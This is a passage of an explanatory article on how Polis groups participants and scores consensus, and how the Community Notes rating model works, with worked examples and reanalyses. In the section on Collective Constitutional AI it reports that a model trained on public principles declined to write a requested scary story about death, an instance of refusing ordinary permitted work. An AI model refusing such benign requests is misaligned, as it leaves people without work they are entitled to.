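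By August 2026, the Polis-like platforms Agora and Voxit had switched from the Polis engine to Red Dwarf, a separate Python implementation. According to its change log, published by Polis Community, Red Dwarf has adjustable lower and upper limits on *K*, so Polis-like platforms may not all search from two to five groups.

From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug also changed which statements people saw. When choosing a statement to show, Polis normally gives more weight to those that are new, attract agreement or separate participants on the map. According to *It Takes Three to Converse*, a statement with ten agreements gets 121 times the weight of one with ten disagreements, if the two are equally divisive. The bug gave all statements the same weight. Votes from that period are therefore spread differently across statements, which can affect both the map and the number of votes behind each approval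 rate.

### Multiplying the approval rates

Once it has the groups, Polis calculates the *group-informed consensus* of each statement. For a statement *c*,

*score*(*c*) = ∏ (1 + *A*(*g*, *c*)) ÷ (2 + *N*(*g*, *c*)),

where *A*(*g*, *c*) is the number of people in group *g* who agree, *N*(*g*, *c*) is the number in that group who voted on the statement, and ∏ means multiplying the results for all groups. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score.

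The Computational Democracy Project describes each factor as the estimated probability that a random member of the group would agree. The product is therefore the estimated probability that people drawn at random, one from each group, would all agree. The score falls as *K* rises because more people have to agree. The following table omits the added counts of 1 and 2, which make little difference when groups are large.

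| Number of groups | Score if every group approves at 70% | Approval needed in every group to score 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 87% |

A score of 0.3 would therefore be poor in a conversation with two groups and fairly good in one with five. Taking the *K*th root of each score would put them on a common scale and turn every figure in the middle column back into 70 per cent. The order of the statements within a conversation would stay the same, and the scores would still depend on where the borders between groups fall.

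The added counts matter when few people have voted. If seven of ten people in a group agree, the factor is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, instead of 0.70. If nobody in the group has voted, it is 1 ÷ 2. This avoids division by zero, but it also lets a statement rank well without any evidence from one of the groups. If 90 of 100 voters in one group agree with a statement that nobody in a second group has seen, it scores 0.89 × 0.5, or about 0.45. A statement that 65 of 100 voters support in each group scores only 0.42. The first statement ranks higher even though only one group has voted on it, so readers need the vote counts as well as the scores.

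Changing the groups can change which statement ranks first, even when no vote changes. The next table shows the product, again without the added counts, for the four statements and four blocs from the earlier example.

| Groups | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQ; RT | 0.475 | 0.434 | 0.480 | 0.361 | S3 |
| P; Q; RT | 0.194 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.302 | S2 |
| P; Q; R; T | 0.130 | 0.088 | 0.230 | 0.108 | S3 |

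S3 leads when there are two groups. When P and Q separate, S3 falls behind because only 40 per cent of P approve of it, and S2 leads with 70 per cent approval in both P and Q. When R and T also separate, S2 drops to last because only 20 per cent of T approve of it, and S3 leads again. Each split lowers every statement's score, but by different amounts, so the order can change and then change back. Including the added counts does not change which statements lead.

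### A ranking is not a test

Ranking statements by the product involves no threshold, so some statement always comes first. With four groups, S3 has the highest score even though it fails a 60 per cent threshold in P. An organiser who publishes the top statements in a Polis ranking as "points of consensus" therefore needs to check each group's approval rate separately.

A cut-off on the product cannot replace that check. Without the added counts, a score of at least 0.60 guarantees that every group approves at 60 per cent or more, because no other factor can exceed 1. But with five groups, a statement with equal approval in each would need about 90 per cent to reach that score. A statement with exactly 60 per cent approval in every group scores 0.36 with two groups and 0.08 with five, so any statement scoring lower must have less than 60 per cent approval in at least one group. Between these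 limits, a statement can pass or fail the check. With PQ and RT, S4 scores just over 0.36 because its 86 per cent approval in PQ offsets its 42 per cent in RT, but it fails because of RT.

The Computational Democracy Project notes, in a list of ideas for analysing conversations, that even 90 per cent agreement can conceal a very important minority viewpoint. Multiplying agreement across groups is meant to protect such minorities. If everyone in a group of 900 supports a statement and everyone in a group of 100 opposes it, total support is 90 per cent, but the score is about 0.01. A statement with 70 per cent support in both groups scores far higher, at 0.49, even though 200 fewer people support it.

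This protects the 100 people only if the clustering gives them a group of their own. If k-means merges them into the larger group, or if the map doesn't capture their disagreement, the score reflects only the 90 per cent. The Computational Democracy Project warns of this dependence on the groups. It concludes that the choice of clustering algorithm needs careful thought, and suggests that algorithms could be compared partly by their effect on this score.

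Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial Media*, object to the formula itself. They write that the product "captures a crucial goal" but is, to their knowledge, "largely ad hoc". They contrast it with Community Notes, which uses regression analysis to estimate a note's quality separately from its partisan appeal. The objection seems fair. One can read the product as the chance that a panel of one random member from each group would be unanimous, but that doesn't explain why a consultation should be scored by such a panel, whatever the groups' sizes.

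In practice, the formula may matter less than the grouping. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) scored statements from four Polis conversations by the lower of two groups' approval rates, and found that this score closely tracked the product. All four conversations had two main groups, so the result may not hold for four or five groups. When the four blocs in the example are grouped as PQ and RT, the two formulas disagree only over a near tie. The product puts S3 first by 0.480 to 0.475, while the lowest approval rate favours S1. Separating P from Q puts S2 first under both formulas.

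## What the records of Polis conversations show about the number of groups

In *It Takes Three to Converse* (August 2026), Lodewijk Gelauff found that in three of every eight conversations, clustering only the final votes gives a different number of groups from the one Polis reported. Gelauff had found no earlier large-scale study of Polis results. The study did not count the statements that every group would accept.

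### 119 conversations, counted twice

Anyone can run Polis on their own server, so no public index of conversations exists. Gelauff searched the web for mentions of Polis conversations and collected 329 sets of exported data. Removing 56 duplicates, two demonstrations and one nearly empty set, and adding one conversation published as a spreadsheet, left 271 conversations with 8.6 million votes. Gelauff then dropped 94 with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a single clear voting period, two with suspect votes and six described only as "quarantined". That left 119 conversations with 6.9 million votes.

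The conversations are not a random sample, since Gelauff could find only those whose organisers had made the data public, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, with about 79 votes per statement. If Polis divides such a conversation into four equal groups, each group's approval rate for a statement rests on about 20 votes, so few that the statement could fail by chance.

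Gelauff reclustered the final votes from 112 of the conversations without starting from the axes and centres left over from earlier updates. The reclustering used Polis's own settings, including its limits on *K*.

| Source of the count | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis's own report (114 conversations) | 85 | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Final votes clustered afresh (112 conversations) | 70 | 15 | 15 | 12 |

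Gelauff found that the number of groups Polis reported matched the recomputed number in 70 conversations. The recomputed number was higher in 33 and lower in nine. Polis reported four or five groups in 8 per cent of conversations, while the recomputation produced that many in 24 per cent.

Two is the lowest number of groups the Polis software can choose, so for a conversation reported with two groups, the number could only stay the same or rise. The nine conversations whose number fell must all have been reported with three or more groups. There were at most 29 such conversations, so the number fell in at least 31 per cent of them. The records therefore do not establish that Polis undercounts groups.

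Part of the upward lean may come from the way conversations begin. Every conversation starts so small that Polis allows only two groups, and the software is slow to change the number. Gelauff did not test this explanation. The upper limit may matter too. Twelve recomputed conversations have five groups, the maximum, and a search that allowed more might have divided some of them further, although Gelauff writes that only the lower limit ever constrains the result.

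Gelauff says that deciding which count is right would require a closer study of each conversation.

The study also doesn't show how a different number of groups would affect the consensus. A higher *K* wouldn't necessarily shorten the list of statements acceptable to all groups, because a new clustering may regroup people rather than split the existing groups. Even in the 70 matches, who is grouped with whom may have changed.

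Gelauff reports that 81.7 per cent of 21,432 statements with at least ten votes from people other than their authors drew more agreement than disagreement. Many of these would probably pass a low threshold with either number of groups. The grouping matters more for contested statements and for higher thresholds.

### Why nobody can rebuild the reported groups

Gelauff tried to recover the groups that Polis had originally reported but could not do so "in any meaningful way". Each update starts from the last, so an analyst would have to repeat every update in order, with the votes and moderation decisions that applied at the time. The exports give the time of each vote, but not when the software ran its updates or when a moderator approved or rejected a statement. Gelauff also found several bugs in the code.

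The missing moderation times matter because rejections are common. In the 112 conversations for which Gelauff tabulated them, organisers rejected about 45 per cent of the statements that participants submitted. The data contain about 181,000 votes that people cast on statements before organisers rejected them. These votes can influence the groups until the next update removes them, and even then may still affect the centres from which k-means starts.

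A report of "two groups" partly reflects the order in which people voted and moderators acted. Gelauff advises organisers to cluster the votes again after a conversation closes, and to state what they want to learn from the groups. Clustering again would make the result reproducible, but it would also let organisers try several groupings and publish the one with the most convenient list of agreed statements, unless they commit to a method before they see the votes.

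### The Uber consultation in Taiwan

Participants in a conversation with two groups can also be divided in a second way that the groups do not show. In 2015, vTaiwan, a public process for drafting regulation, used Polis to discuss whether Uber should operate in Taiwan. The organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public. About 100 people wrote nearly 200 statements, and moderators kept 98. Polis divided the 1,238 participants left after filtering into supporters and opponents of Uber.

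That division follows the first axis of the map, which explains 22 per cent of the variance. The second axis mainly reflects attitudes to regulation, which Small and colleagues say were largely independent of views on Uber. It explains only 6.2 per cent of the variance, which they attribute to most people favouring regulation.

The two groups agreed that safety came first, that drivers should have liability insurance and that the government should set fair rules. Several of these points concern regulation, the subject of the second axis. Small and colleagues give approval rates only for Uber's supporters and opponents, which is not enough to tell whether the groups would still have agreed on these points if Polis had separated people by their views on regulation. But one can work out what such a separation would have required.

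With only two groups, it was hardly possible. K-means looks for groups whose members lie close to their centre, which means leaving as little variance as possible inside the groups. A split over regulation could remove at most the 6.2 points of variance on the second axis, even if everyone on each side held exactly the same view. A split over Uber would remove about 14 of the 22 points on the first axis even if opinion formed a bell curve with no gap in the middle. (These figures ignore the correction Polis makes for people who cast few votes.)

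Polis would have needed four groups, not three, to separate supporters from opponents of regulation within both the pro-Uber and anti-Uber camps. Small and colleagues report, from looking at the map, that the people most opposed to regulation tended to be either firmly for Uber or firmly against it. They therefore stood at opposite ends of the first axis, and k-means, which groups people who are close together, would not have put them in the same group.

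It would also have needed gaps in opinion. Suppose four tight clusters of equal size stand at the corners of a rectangle 1.9 times as wide as it is high, which matches the relative spread along the two axes. The average silhouette coefficient would be close to 1 for four groups and about 0.75 for two, so Polis would choose four. If instead each Uber camp held a single view on Uber but was spread evenly along the regulation axis, two groups would score about 0.71 and four about 0.62, so Polis would choose two. The opponents of regulation would be just as far from its supporters, on average, as in the first case, but would not get their own groups.

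Someone with the individual votes could test the consensus without relying on gaps, by dividing each Uber camp according to its members' answers to the statements about regulation and recalculating the approval rates. If most opponents of regulation also accepted compulsory insurance, that agreement would hold across both divisions.

### Choosing principles for a language model

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a Polis grouping helped decide how a chatbot would behave. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults as a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. The participants submitted 1,127 statements about how the chatbot should act, and 275 remained after moderation. Using its standard method, Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, more than the number of participants, and the paper does not explain why.)

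The researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus. Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. They then worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the set of principles Anthropic already used for its Claude models. They wanted the two sets to be similar in length to make training more likely to succeed and the resulting models easier to compare.

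This put the cut-off at 0.723. To reach that score, each group must approve at 72 per cent or more, or at 85 per cent if both approve equally. That is a demanding standard, but the researchers chose it to match the length of an existing document, not because they had judged how much agreement is enough. If Polis had split one of the groups, every score would have fallen or stayed the same, and the same procedure would still have selected 95 ideas. The new set of principles would have been about as long, but its contents might have been different.

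The content of the selected principles affected the model's responses. One of these principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles declined, while the one trained on Anthropic's principles began to tell one.

Huang and colleagues report no other grouping. They did not break the results down by demographic group, citing privacy and the risk of seeming to speak for particular groups. They left tests of their methodological choices to future work, but they published the anonymised votes and their code, so others can run such tests. They suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". But the two groups came from votes on chatbot rules, and the paper does not compare them with party allegiance, so it does not show agreement between parties.

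Arithmetic alone can show how well a highly rated statement would survive regrouping. If a share *a* of all the votes on a statement are agreements, then a group that cast a share *s* of those votes must have an approval rate of at least

1 − (1 − *a*) ÷ *s*.

The top-scoring statement had at least 96 per cent approval in both groups, and therefore overall. Even if everyone who did not agree with it belonged to one group with a tenth of the votes, its approval in that group would still be 60 per cent. The statement would therefore pass a 60 per cent threshold under any division into groups of at least that size. A statement near the cut-off, with 85 per cent approval overall, could miss the same threshold, because its approval in a group with a quarter of the votes could be as low as 40 per cent.

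Huang and colleagues also measured polarisation without using groups. For the median statement, the shares of people who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points, so most of the proposed rules were not very divisive. The groups did divide over statements on the common good and individual liberty, but the researchers had written those statements themselves to start the conversation.

### The missing recount

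No published reanalysis of open Polis votes seems to have varied *K*, the projection or the clustering method and counted how many statements every group still accepts. Gelauff's recomputation comes closest. Gelauff also mentions, without giving figures, that the clustering changed "quite a bit" in initial simulations that accounted for statements that derive from earlier ones.

*It Takes Three to Converse* cites a randomised trial, from a 2024 thesis by Naveen Venkat at MIT, in which people saw summaries of a deliberation, some produced by Polis and others by different algorithms. Participants felt better represented by the summary from an algorithm based on social choice theory than by the Polis summary. The trial measured how people felt about the summaries, not whether the statements in them would pass under another grouping.

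Another proposal, from Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, is to change the projection by giving less weight to statements that resemble many others in meaning. Currently, an issue gains influence on the map when people submit more statements about it. The researchers see some merit in this, since people may write most about what matters most to them, but warn that someone could exploit it to entrench divisive issues and suppress new perspectives. They leave the reweighting idea to future work.

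Grossi (2026) raises two further problems in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*. Principal component analysis is not designed for yes-or-no data, and k-means can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own position. The group's approval rate may then be a poor guide to what those people think. Grossi points to "fair clustering" methods, some of which aim to represent participants better. Researchers doing a recount could compare these methods with the one Polis uses, and check whether the people whom k-means represents badly reject statements that their assigned groups accept.

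### Are the groups found or made?

Some critics argue that Polis produces the agreement it is said to discover. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, contrasts the idea that people reach consensus by discussing an issue with the idea that consensus already exists in their opinions and software only has to reveal it. Connor attributes the second idea to Polis's developers and calls the result "illusions of consensus". Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam, told Connor that the association had stopped using Polis after one experiment. The software had identified a consensus among statements that, in his view, were not substantively connected.

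A better choice of *K* would not answer this objection, because every grouping would still be based on votes on separate sentences. Connor relies mainly on press coverage and the developers' talks and papers, which are good evidence of how people describe Polis but not of whether its groups match real divisions.

*Sorting a Public* uses data from the Uber consultation to examine how users, moderators and algorithms together formed and re-formed the issue over time. On this view, the participants' opinions are only one source of the groups, which fits Gelauff's finding that moderation and earlier updates affect the grouping.

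The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, does not claim that its grouping is the only correct one. It allows "opinion group" to mean either a group that the software finds or a hypothetical type of opinion that drives people's votes. It is trying other clustering methods for analysis after a conversation, but is unlikely to add them to the live software without careful thought about the trade-offs. This position is a reasonable reply to the criticism that Polis has picked the wrong groups. But because other groupings are possible, a report that "all groups agreed" is incomplete unless the organisers say how they drew the groups and whether other plausible groupings give the same result.

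Some evidence suggests that the broadest divisions are real. In 2018, about 2,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss how to improve the area. When Small, Vendrov and colleagues asked the language model Claude to summarise the votes of the two groups, it described one as more progressive and the other as more conservative, with disagreements over LGBTQ rights, marijuana and immigration. Polis had received no party labels, yet its groups resembled a familiar political divide. The Uber groups also matched a dispute that existed before the consultation. These cases support the main split, but they don't show exactly where the border between the groups falls or justify using only two groups.

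Polis could also help create groups by showing them to people. Its designers chose to show participants a map of the opinion groups, hoping this would help them see common ground. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that participants may see results while they are still taking part. If some then vote with the group they see themselves in, the map will sharpen the division it shows. Organisers can switch the map off, but in 2021 Small and colleagues wrote that no study had examined how the display settings affect behaviour. Researchers could test this by showing the map to a random half of the participants and comparing how sharply each half divides.

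## How a rating model draws sides without naming groups

Community Notes places raters along an axis of disagreement instead of in groups. Its *matrix factorisation* model predicts each rating from a few numbers it learns for each rater and note, and a note does well if it gets more support than the raters' and note's positions on the axis explain. The sides depend on three choices instead of on *K*: how many axes the model has, how heavily the fitting penalises each kind of number, and whose ratings count.

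### The four terms of a prediction

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the model when Birdwatch was still the feature's name. It gives a "helpful" rating the value 1 and a "not helpful" rating 0. The current version also counts "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. The prediction for rater *u* and note *n* is

*r̂*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

The global intercept *μ* reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept *i*ᵤ is higher for more lenient raters. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on the axis, and their product is positive when both lie on the same side of zero. The *note intercept* *i*ₙ is the support for the note that the other terms don't explain.

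Suppose *μ* is 0.2 and a note has an intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0.6. For a rater of average leniency at position 0.5, the prediction is 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8. For an equally lenient rater at −0.5, it is 0.2.

Recommender systems use the same formula to predict which films each person will like. Community Notes uses only the note intercept, so every reader gets the same result. In the basic version, a note counts as helpful and is shown publicly if its intercept is at least 0.40. A note at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and a note in between needs more ratings.

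Few notes reach 0.40. In the public data up to January 2025, about 60 per cent of ratings were "helpful", but only 8 per cent of notes had helpful status, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper written partly by X's Community Notes team.

### Why support from one side counts for little

The fitting chooses all these numbers together to minimise

Σ (*r*ᵤₙ − *r̂*ᵤₙ)² + 0.15 × (*i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ² + *μ*²) + 0.03 × (*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²).

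The first part is the squared error of the predictions. The rest is a penalty on large values, which is five times as heavy for an intercept as for a factor of the same size. Fitting the model this way therefore attributes ratings to people's positions as far as possible, and raises a note's intercept mainly for support that positions cannot explain. Wojcik and colleagues chose these penalties because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

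Selvam and colleagues picture the result as a straight line fitted to a graph of a note's ratings. The horizontal axis shows each rater's position, and the vertical axis shows their rating minus the global and rater intercepts. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's factor, and the line's height at position zero is the note's intercept.

The following table applies the penalties to four invented notes. Every rater is at −0.5 or +0.5, and the global and rater intercepts add up to 0.2 for each of them. The raters' numbers stay fixed, and each note has the average number of ratings. The last column shows what each note's intercept would be if both penalties were 0.03.

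| Who rates the note helpful | Share of ratings that are "helpful" | Note intercept | With equal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with both sides equally represented | 100% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| One side only, with both sides equally represented | 50% | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| One side only, and it casts nine ratings in ten | 90% | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| One side, and nobody from the other side has rated | 100% | 0.33 | 0.63 |

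Only the first note reaches 0.40 with the actual penalties. The third would have passed under the old rule, which required 84 per cent of ratings to be "helpful". X abandoned that rule on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Under the new rule, adding more ratings from the same side makes little difference, because the few ratings from the other side still keep the line low at their end.

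The fourth note shows why the penalties differ. Its ratings all come from one position, so they determine the line's height there but not its slope. The model can fit the approval with a high intercept, meaning that everyone would like the note, or with a large factor, meaning that this side in particular would. With equal penalties, the fit attributes most of the approval to the intercept, and the note passes without any ratings from the other side. The heavier penalty on the intercept shifts more of the approval to the factor.

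The penalties also, in effect, require a minimum number of ratings. Selvam and colleagues report that X scales them by the average number of ratings per note, rather than by each note's own count. A note that every rater liked, but that had only a tenth of the average number of ratings, would therefore get an intercept of only 0.32 and stay hidden.

### The number of axes decides who must agree

The *rank* of the model is the number of factors it gives each rater and each note. A rank of 1 places them all on a line, while a rank of 2 places them on a plane, where the model multiplies the rater's factor by the note's on each axis and adds the two products.

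Suppose 80 per cent of a note's raters trust institutions such as health agencies, and all rate the note helpful. The other 20 per cent distrust institutions and rate it unhelpful. Each camp is half left-wing and half right-wing. The calculation below simplifies the fit by omitting penalties and combining the three intercepts into one *baseline*, the predicted rating at position zero.

If the model's only axis runs from left to right, 80 per cent of the raters at each end approve, so the best-fitting line is flat and the baseline is 0.8. If the model has an axis for trust, with the camps at +1 and −1, the line runs from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, and the baseline is 0.5. If 0.2 of the baseline again comes from the global and rater intercepts, the note intercept is 0.6 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. With the same ratings, the note is therefore above the threshold of 0.40 in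 the first model and below it in the second.

When the model has no axis for a disagreement, the result depends on how many raters are in each camp. The first baseline would be 0.95 if the trusting camp had 95 per cent of the raters, and 0.55 if it had 55 per cent. The second baseline would stay at 0.5 in both cases, because the line depends on what each camp thinks, not on how many people are in it.

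Splitting a group can only remove statements from the jointly acceptable set, whereas raising the rank gives the model a new axis, which can also add notes. Suppose everyone in a camp with 30 per cent of the raters approves of a note, as do 40 per cent of the other camp. By head count the baseline is 0.58, which leaves a note intercept of 0.38, just below the threshold. With the camps at +1 and −1 on their own axis, the baseline is 0.70 and the note intercept is 0.50, so the note passes. An extra axis protects small camps from being outvoted, but it also gives their approval more weight.

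The trust example doesn't show how often this happens, only that it can. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the model to X's data with one axis and with two. Notes that divided people along the second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions, had low intercepts in both versions.

### Why the designers kept one axis

Wojcik and colleagues had only about 7,000 notes and 124,000 ratings after removing notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. In so small a sample, extra factors could easily have fitted noise. A second factor reduced the error on ratings not used in the fitting only from 0.076 to 0.073, and it made the results harder to interpret and replicate. The team expected to add factors as more contributors joined.

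By January 2025 the data contained 126.9 million ratings, yet Selvam and colleagues report that the production model still has a single factor. Another reason they give for keeping it is that a model with more factors might start bridging differences over writing style, tone or humour, so that a note would need approval both from people who enjoy jokes and from people who don't. They write that one factor has worked because it captures the main disagreement, which is typically political.

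This second reason is a judgement about which disagreements should count, and more data cannot settle it. Organisers who name their groups beforehand make the same judgement, but openly. With a rank of 1, the designers let the ratings determine the axis and rely on politics dividing raters more than anything else does.

Early surveys suggest that relying on politics was reasonable. Wojcik and colleagues asked Twitter users whether notes were helpful. Notes chosen by matrix factorisation scored about three percentage points higher among Democrats and ten points higher among Republicans than notes chosen by simpler rules, although the model had no information on party. Nearly 80 per cent of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the model's selections helpful. A rule that required 60 per cent approval in each party would have rejected such a set, but the last survey also included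 notes that scored too low for public display.

### What does the work of *K*

Wojcik and colleagues preferred a continuous scale to clusters like those of Polis because clustering requires extra assumptions. Two people who almost agree can be put in different clusters, but on a continuous scale they have nearly the same position and nearly the same effect on a note's intercept.

The note intercept still depends on where the scale's zero is. In the trust example, zero was midway between the camps. If it were at the average rater, the camps would be at +0.4 and −1.6, and the baseline would return to 0.8, the head-count result. The ratings alone cannot show which zero is right, because moving the zero and adjusting every note's intercept to match leaves all predictions unchanged.

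The penalties decide between these possibilities. The penalty on rater factors pulls zero toward the average rater, because the sum of squared distances is smallest from the mean. The heavier penalty on note intercepts pulls zero toward the point that keeps those intercepts small, which would be midway between the camps if, for example, half the notes appealed only to one camp and half only to the other. So even when the model has the right axis, the size of each camp can affect the result by shifting zero.

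The pool of raters also matters because the model learns its axis from their disagreements. The original software fitted the model twice. After the first fit, it gave notes provisional labels and removed raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66 per cent of the time. This filter and another based on the quality of raters' own notes removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. The filters were meant to keep careless or malicious raters from influencing the scores. X's documentation still describes a similar filter, which requires ten ratings from each rater and excludes contributors whose helpfulness scores are too low.

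Such a filter can also remove people who sincerely disagree along an axis the model lacks. Suppose the left-right model provisionally labels the note in the trust example helpful, and half of the labelled notes that the distrustful camp rated early are like it. If the camp's ratings match the labels on all the other notes, they match 50 per cent overall, and the filter removes the whole camp. When the model is fitted again without the camp's ratings, the note's baseline rises from 0.8 to 1.0.

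The pool of raters also changes after X displays a note, because many more people then see it. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 displayed notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 and found that 30.2 per cent later lost their helpful status, meaning that the larger pool's ratings no longer satisfied the rule. After display, people who had usually agreed with the note's author gave more positive ratings, and people who had usually disagreed gave more negative ones.

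The bridging rule may change the positions the model estimates. Bertani and colleagues compared ratings from the eight months before X introduced bridging with those from the seven months after. The estimated positions of raters and notes became less divided into two camps, even among contributors active in both periods. People who know that a note needs support from both sides may rate differently, though the study cannot separate this effect from other changes on the platform at the time.

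### What X has added to the basic model

X now runs several versions of the model on different sets of ratings. X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes a Core model for areas where Community Notes is well established. This model uses only ratings from people in those areas, and only for notes that received most of their ratings there. These notes need agreement from people at both ends of the axis within the established areas, and objections from elsewhere do not count.

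According to *mf_group_scorer.py*, a file in X's published source code, each group model uses only the ratings of one predefined group of contributors. It scores a note only if a member of the group wrote it and at least 80 per cent of the note's ratings came from the group. X therefore divides some contributors into named groups, but it does not require those groups to agree with each other. Each model looks for agreement between opposing sides within its own group.

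X's *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024) explains that some subjects have divisions that a general axis represents poorly, so topic models add a test for them. X lists a few words for each topic, such as "Messi" and "Ronaldo", and assigns posts to the topic if their notes contain those words. X then uses a classifier to find more posts on the same subject. The topic model learns its own axis from the notes on these posts, and that axis might separate fans of rival footballers instead of left and right.

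A topic model cannot get a note published, but it can block one if the note's intercept on the topic axis is below 0.25 or its factor is above 0.5 in either direction. It does so only if at least five raters on each side of the topic axis have rated the note. A note on such a topic has to do well on two separately learned axes, although each model has only one (rank 1). X does not apply the rater filter in topic models because it would remove too much data, so people whose ratings the Core model excludes can still help block a note through a topic model. This protection exists only for subjects on X's list.

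Two further checks repeat the scoring with different sets of raters. Selvam and colleagues report that X recalculates the intercept without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and holds a note back for more ratings if the result is too low. X also recalculates it using only the ratings it requested from contributors, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the original. The note therefore needs support from those contributors as well as from people who chose to rate it.

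Other additions concern how evenly the two sides support a note. A note's intercept is closer to the average of the two sides' approval rates than to the lower rate. In the setting of the earlier table, with equal numbers on each side, a note that 100 per cent of one side and 40 per cent of the other find helpful has an intercept of 0.43, enough to pass. But Andreou and Sirivianos list a limit of 0.5 on a note's factor among the rules that X now applies, and this note is blocked because its factor is 0.54. A note with approval rates of 95 and 45 per cent has the same intercept, but its factor of 0.45 is within the limit.

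X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from people with positive factors and four from people with negative factors, and the minimum is sometimes higher. The term in the source code is "net helpful" ratings. If that means helpful ratings minus unhelpful ones, the note with 95 and 45 per cent would fail after all. This check again divides people into two groups, split at zero. Two people just either side of zero may have nearly identical rating records but count towards different minimums.

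A rule from February 2025 uses the same border to reject notes. X labels a note "not helpful" if its average rating is 0.4 or less on each side, the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or less, and at least three people on each side have rated it.

X also sorts raters into three bands, divided at −0.3 and +0.3, and uses them in a separate model that predicts whether a note will lose its helpful status. The bands do not affect who must agree. According to X, the separate model can delay a note by up to 180 minutes while more ratings arrive, and matrix factorisation then determines the final status.

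## What the Community Notes ratings show about a second line of disagreement

The designers of Community Notes kept a single axis of disagreement partly because they feared that extra ones would fit noise. Andreou and Sirivianos used the ratings that X publishes to refit the base model with up to three factors. They found a second line of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, but little sign of a third. One axis therefore doesn't fully describe how people rate notes, though this doesn't settle whether a note should need support from both ends of the second axis.

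Their main fit used the data X released on 14 June 2026 and kept X's penalties. After they applied the same minimum numbers of ratings as *Birdwatch*, the data covered 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million raters gave to 2.33 million notes.

### Counting axes by prediction

Extra factors let a model match the ratings used to fit it more closely, because they give it more numbers to adjust. Chuai and colleagues, who wanted a fine-grained measure of which raters resemble each other, used 200 factors and no penalties. Their model reproduced the ratings very well, scoring 0.96 out of 1, but the average rater had cast only about 85 of them. With 200 adjustable numbers for someone with 85 ratings, a model can simply memorise the ratings, so the close fit is no evidence of 200 kinds of disagreement. (Chuai and colleagues were not trying to count axes.)

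A better test is to predict ratings that were not used to fit the model, because a factor that captures only noise will not improve those predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to 98 per cent of the ratings and compared its predictions with the other 2 per cent.

| Number of factors | Error on hidden ratings | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.0687 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.0185 |
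| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.0008 |

The second factor cuts the prediction error by 6 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction from the first. The third cuts it by roughly a twentieth as much as the second. The error is the root mean square difference between predicted and actual ratings, on the model's scale from 0 to 1, and the reductions are calculated from unrounded errors.

These figures come from a smaller release of 5 July 2026, with 55.7 million ratings. X keeps only its latest release online, so the June ratings disappeared before Andreou and Sirivianos could finish the comparison on them. They had tested up to two factors on the June ratings, and the error fell from 0.2936 to 0.2784 with two.

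Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) give two reasons against adding factors in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. A typical rater has rated fewer than 1 per cent of all notes, so extra factors may absorb noise and make every other estimate less stable. They add that a single dimension explains over 83 per cent of the variation in votes in the US Congress. But a second factor also improved predictions in their own tests, on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. The average squared error on ratings hidden from the model was about 0.08 with one factor and 0.071 with two. This reduction is proportionally close to the 12 per cent fall in squared error that Andreou and Sirivianos found.

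### Why the size of an axis proves nothing

A more obvious way to count axes is to measure how much of the spread in the notes' positions each one accounts for. In the main fit, the first axis accounts for 57.4 per cent and the second for 42.6 per cent, so by this measure the second looks almost as important as the first.

To test how informative such a figure is, Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random among all the rater-note pairs. Each rater was still paired with the same notes, but the ratings no longer reflected anyone's opinion. When they fitted two factors to the shuffled data, each accounted for half of the spread, but the two factors predicted hidden ratings no better than a model with no factors.

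The even split makes sense because noise has no main direction, and every factor in the model gets fitted to chance patterns. With three factors and the real July ratings, the shares were 36, 33 and 31 per cent. The third factor barely improves prediction even though its share is nearly as large as the others, so the shares alone don't show how many axes are important.

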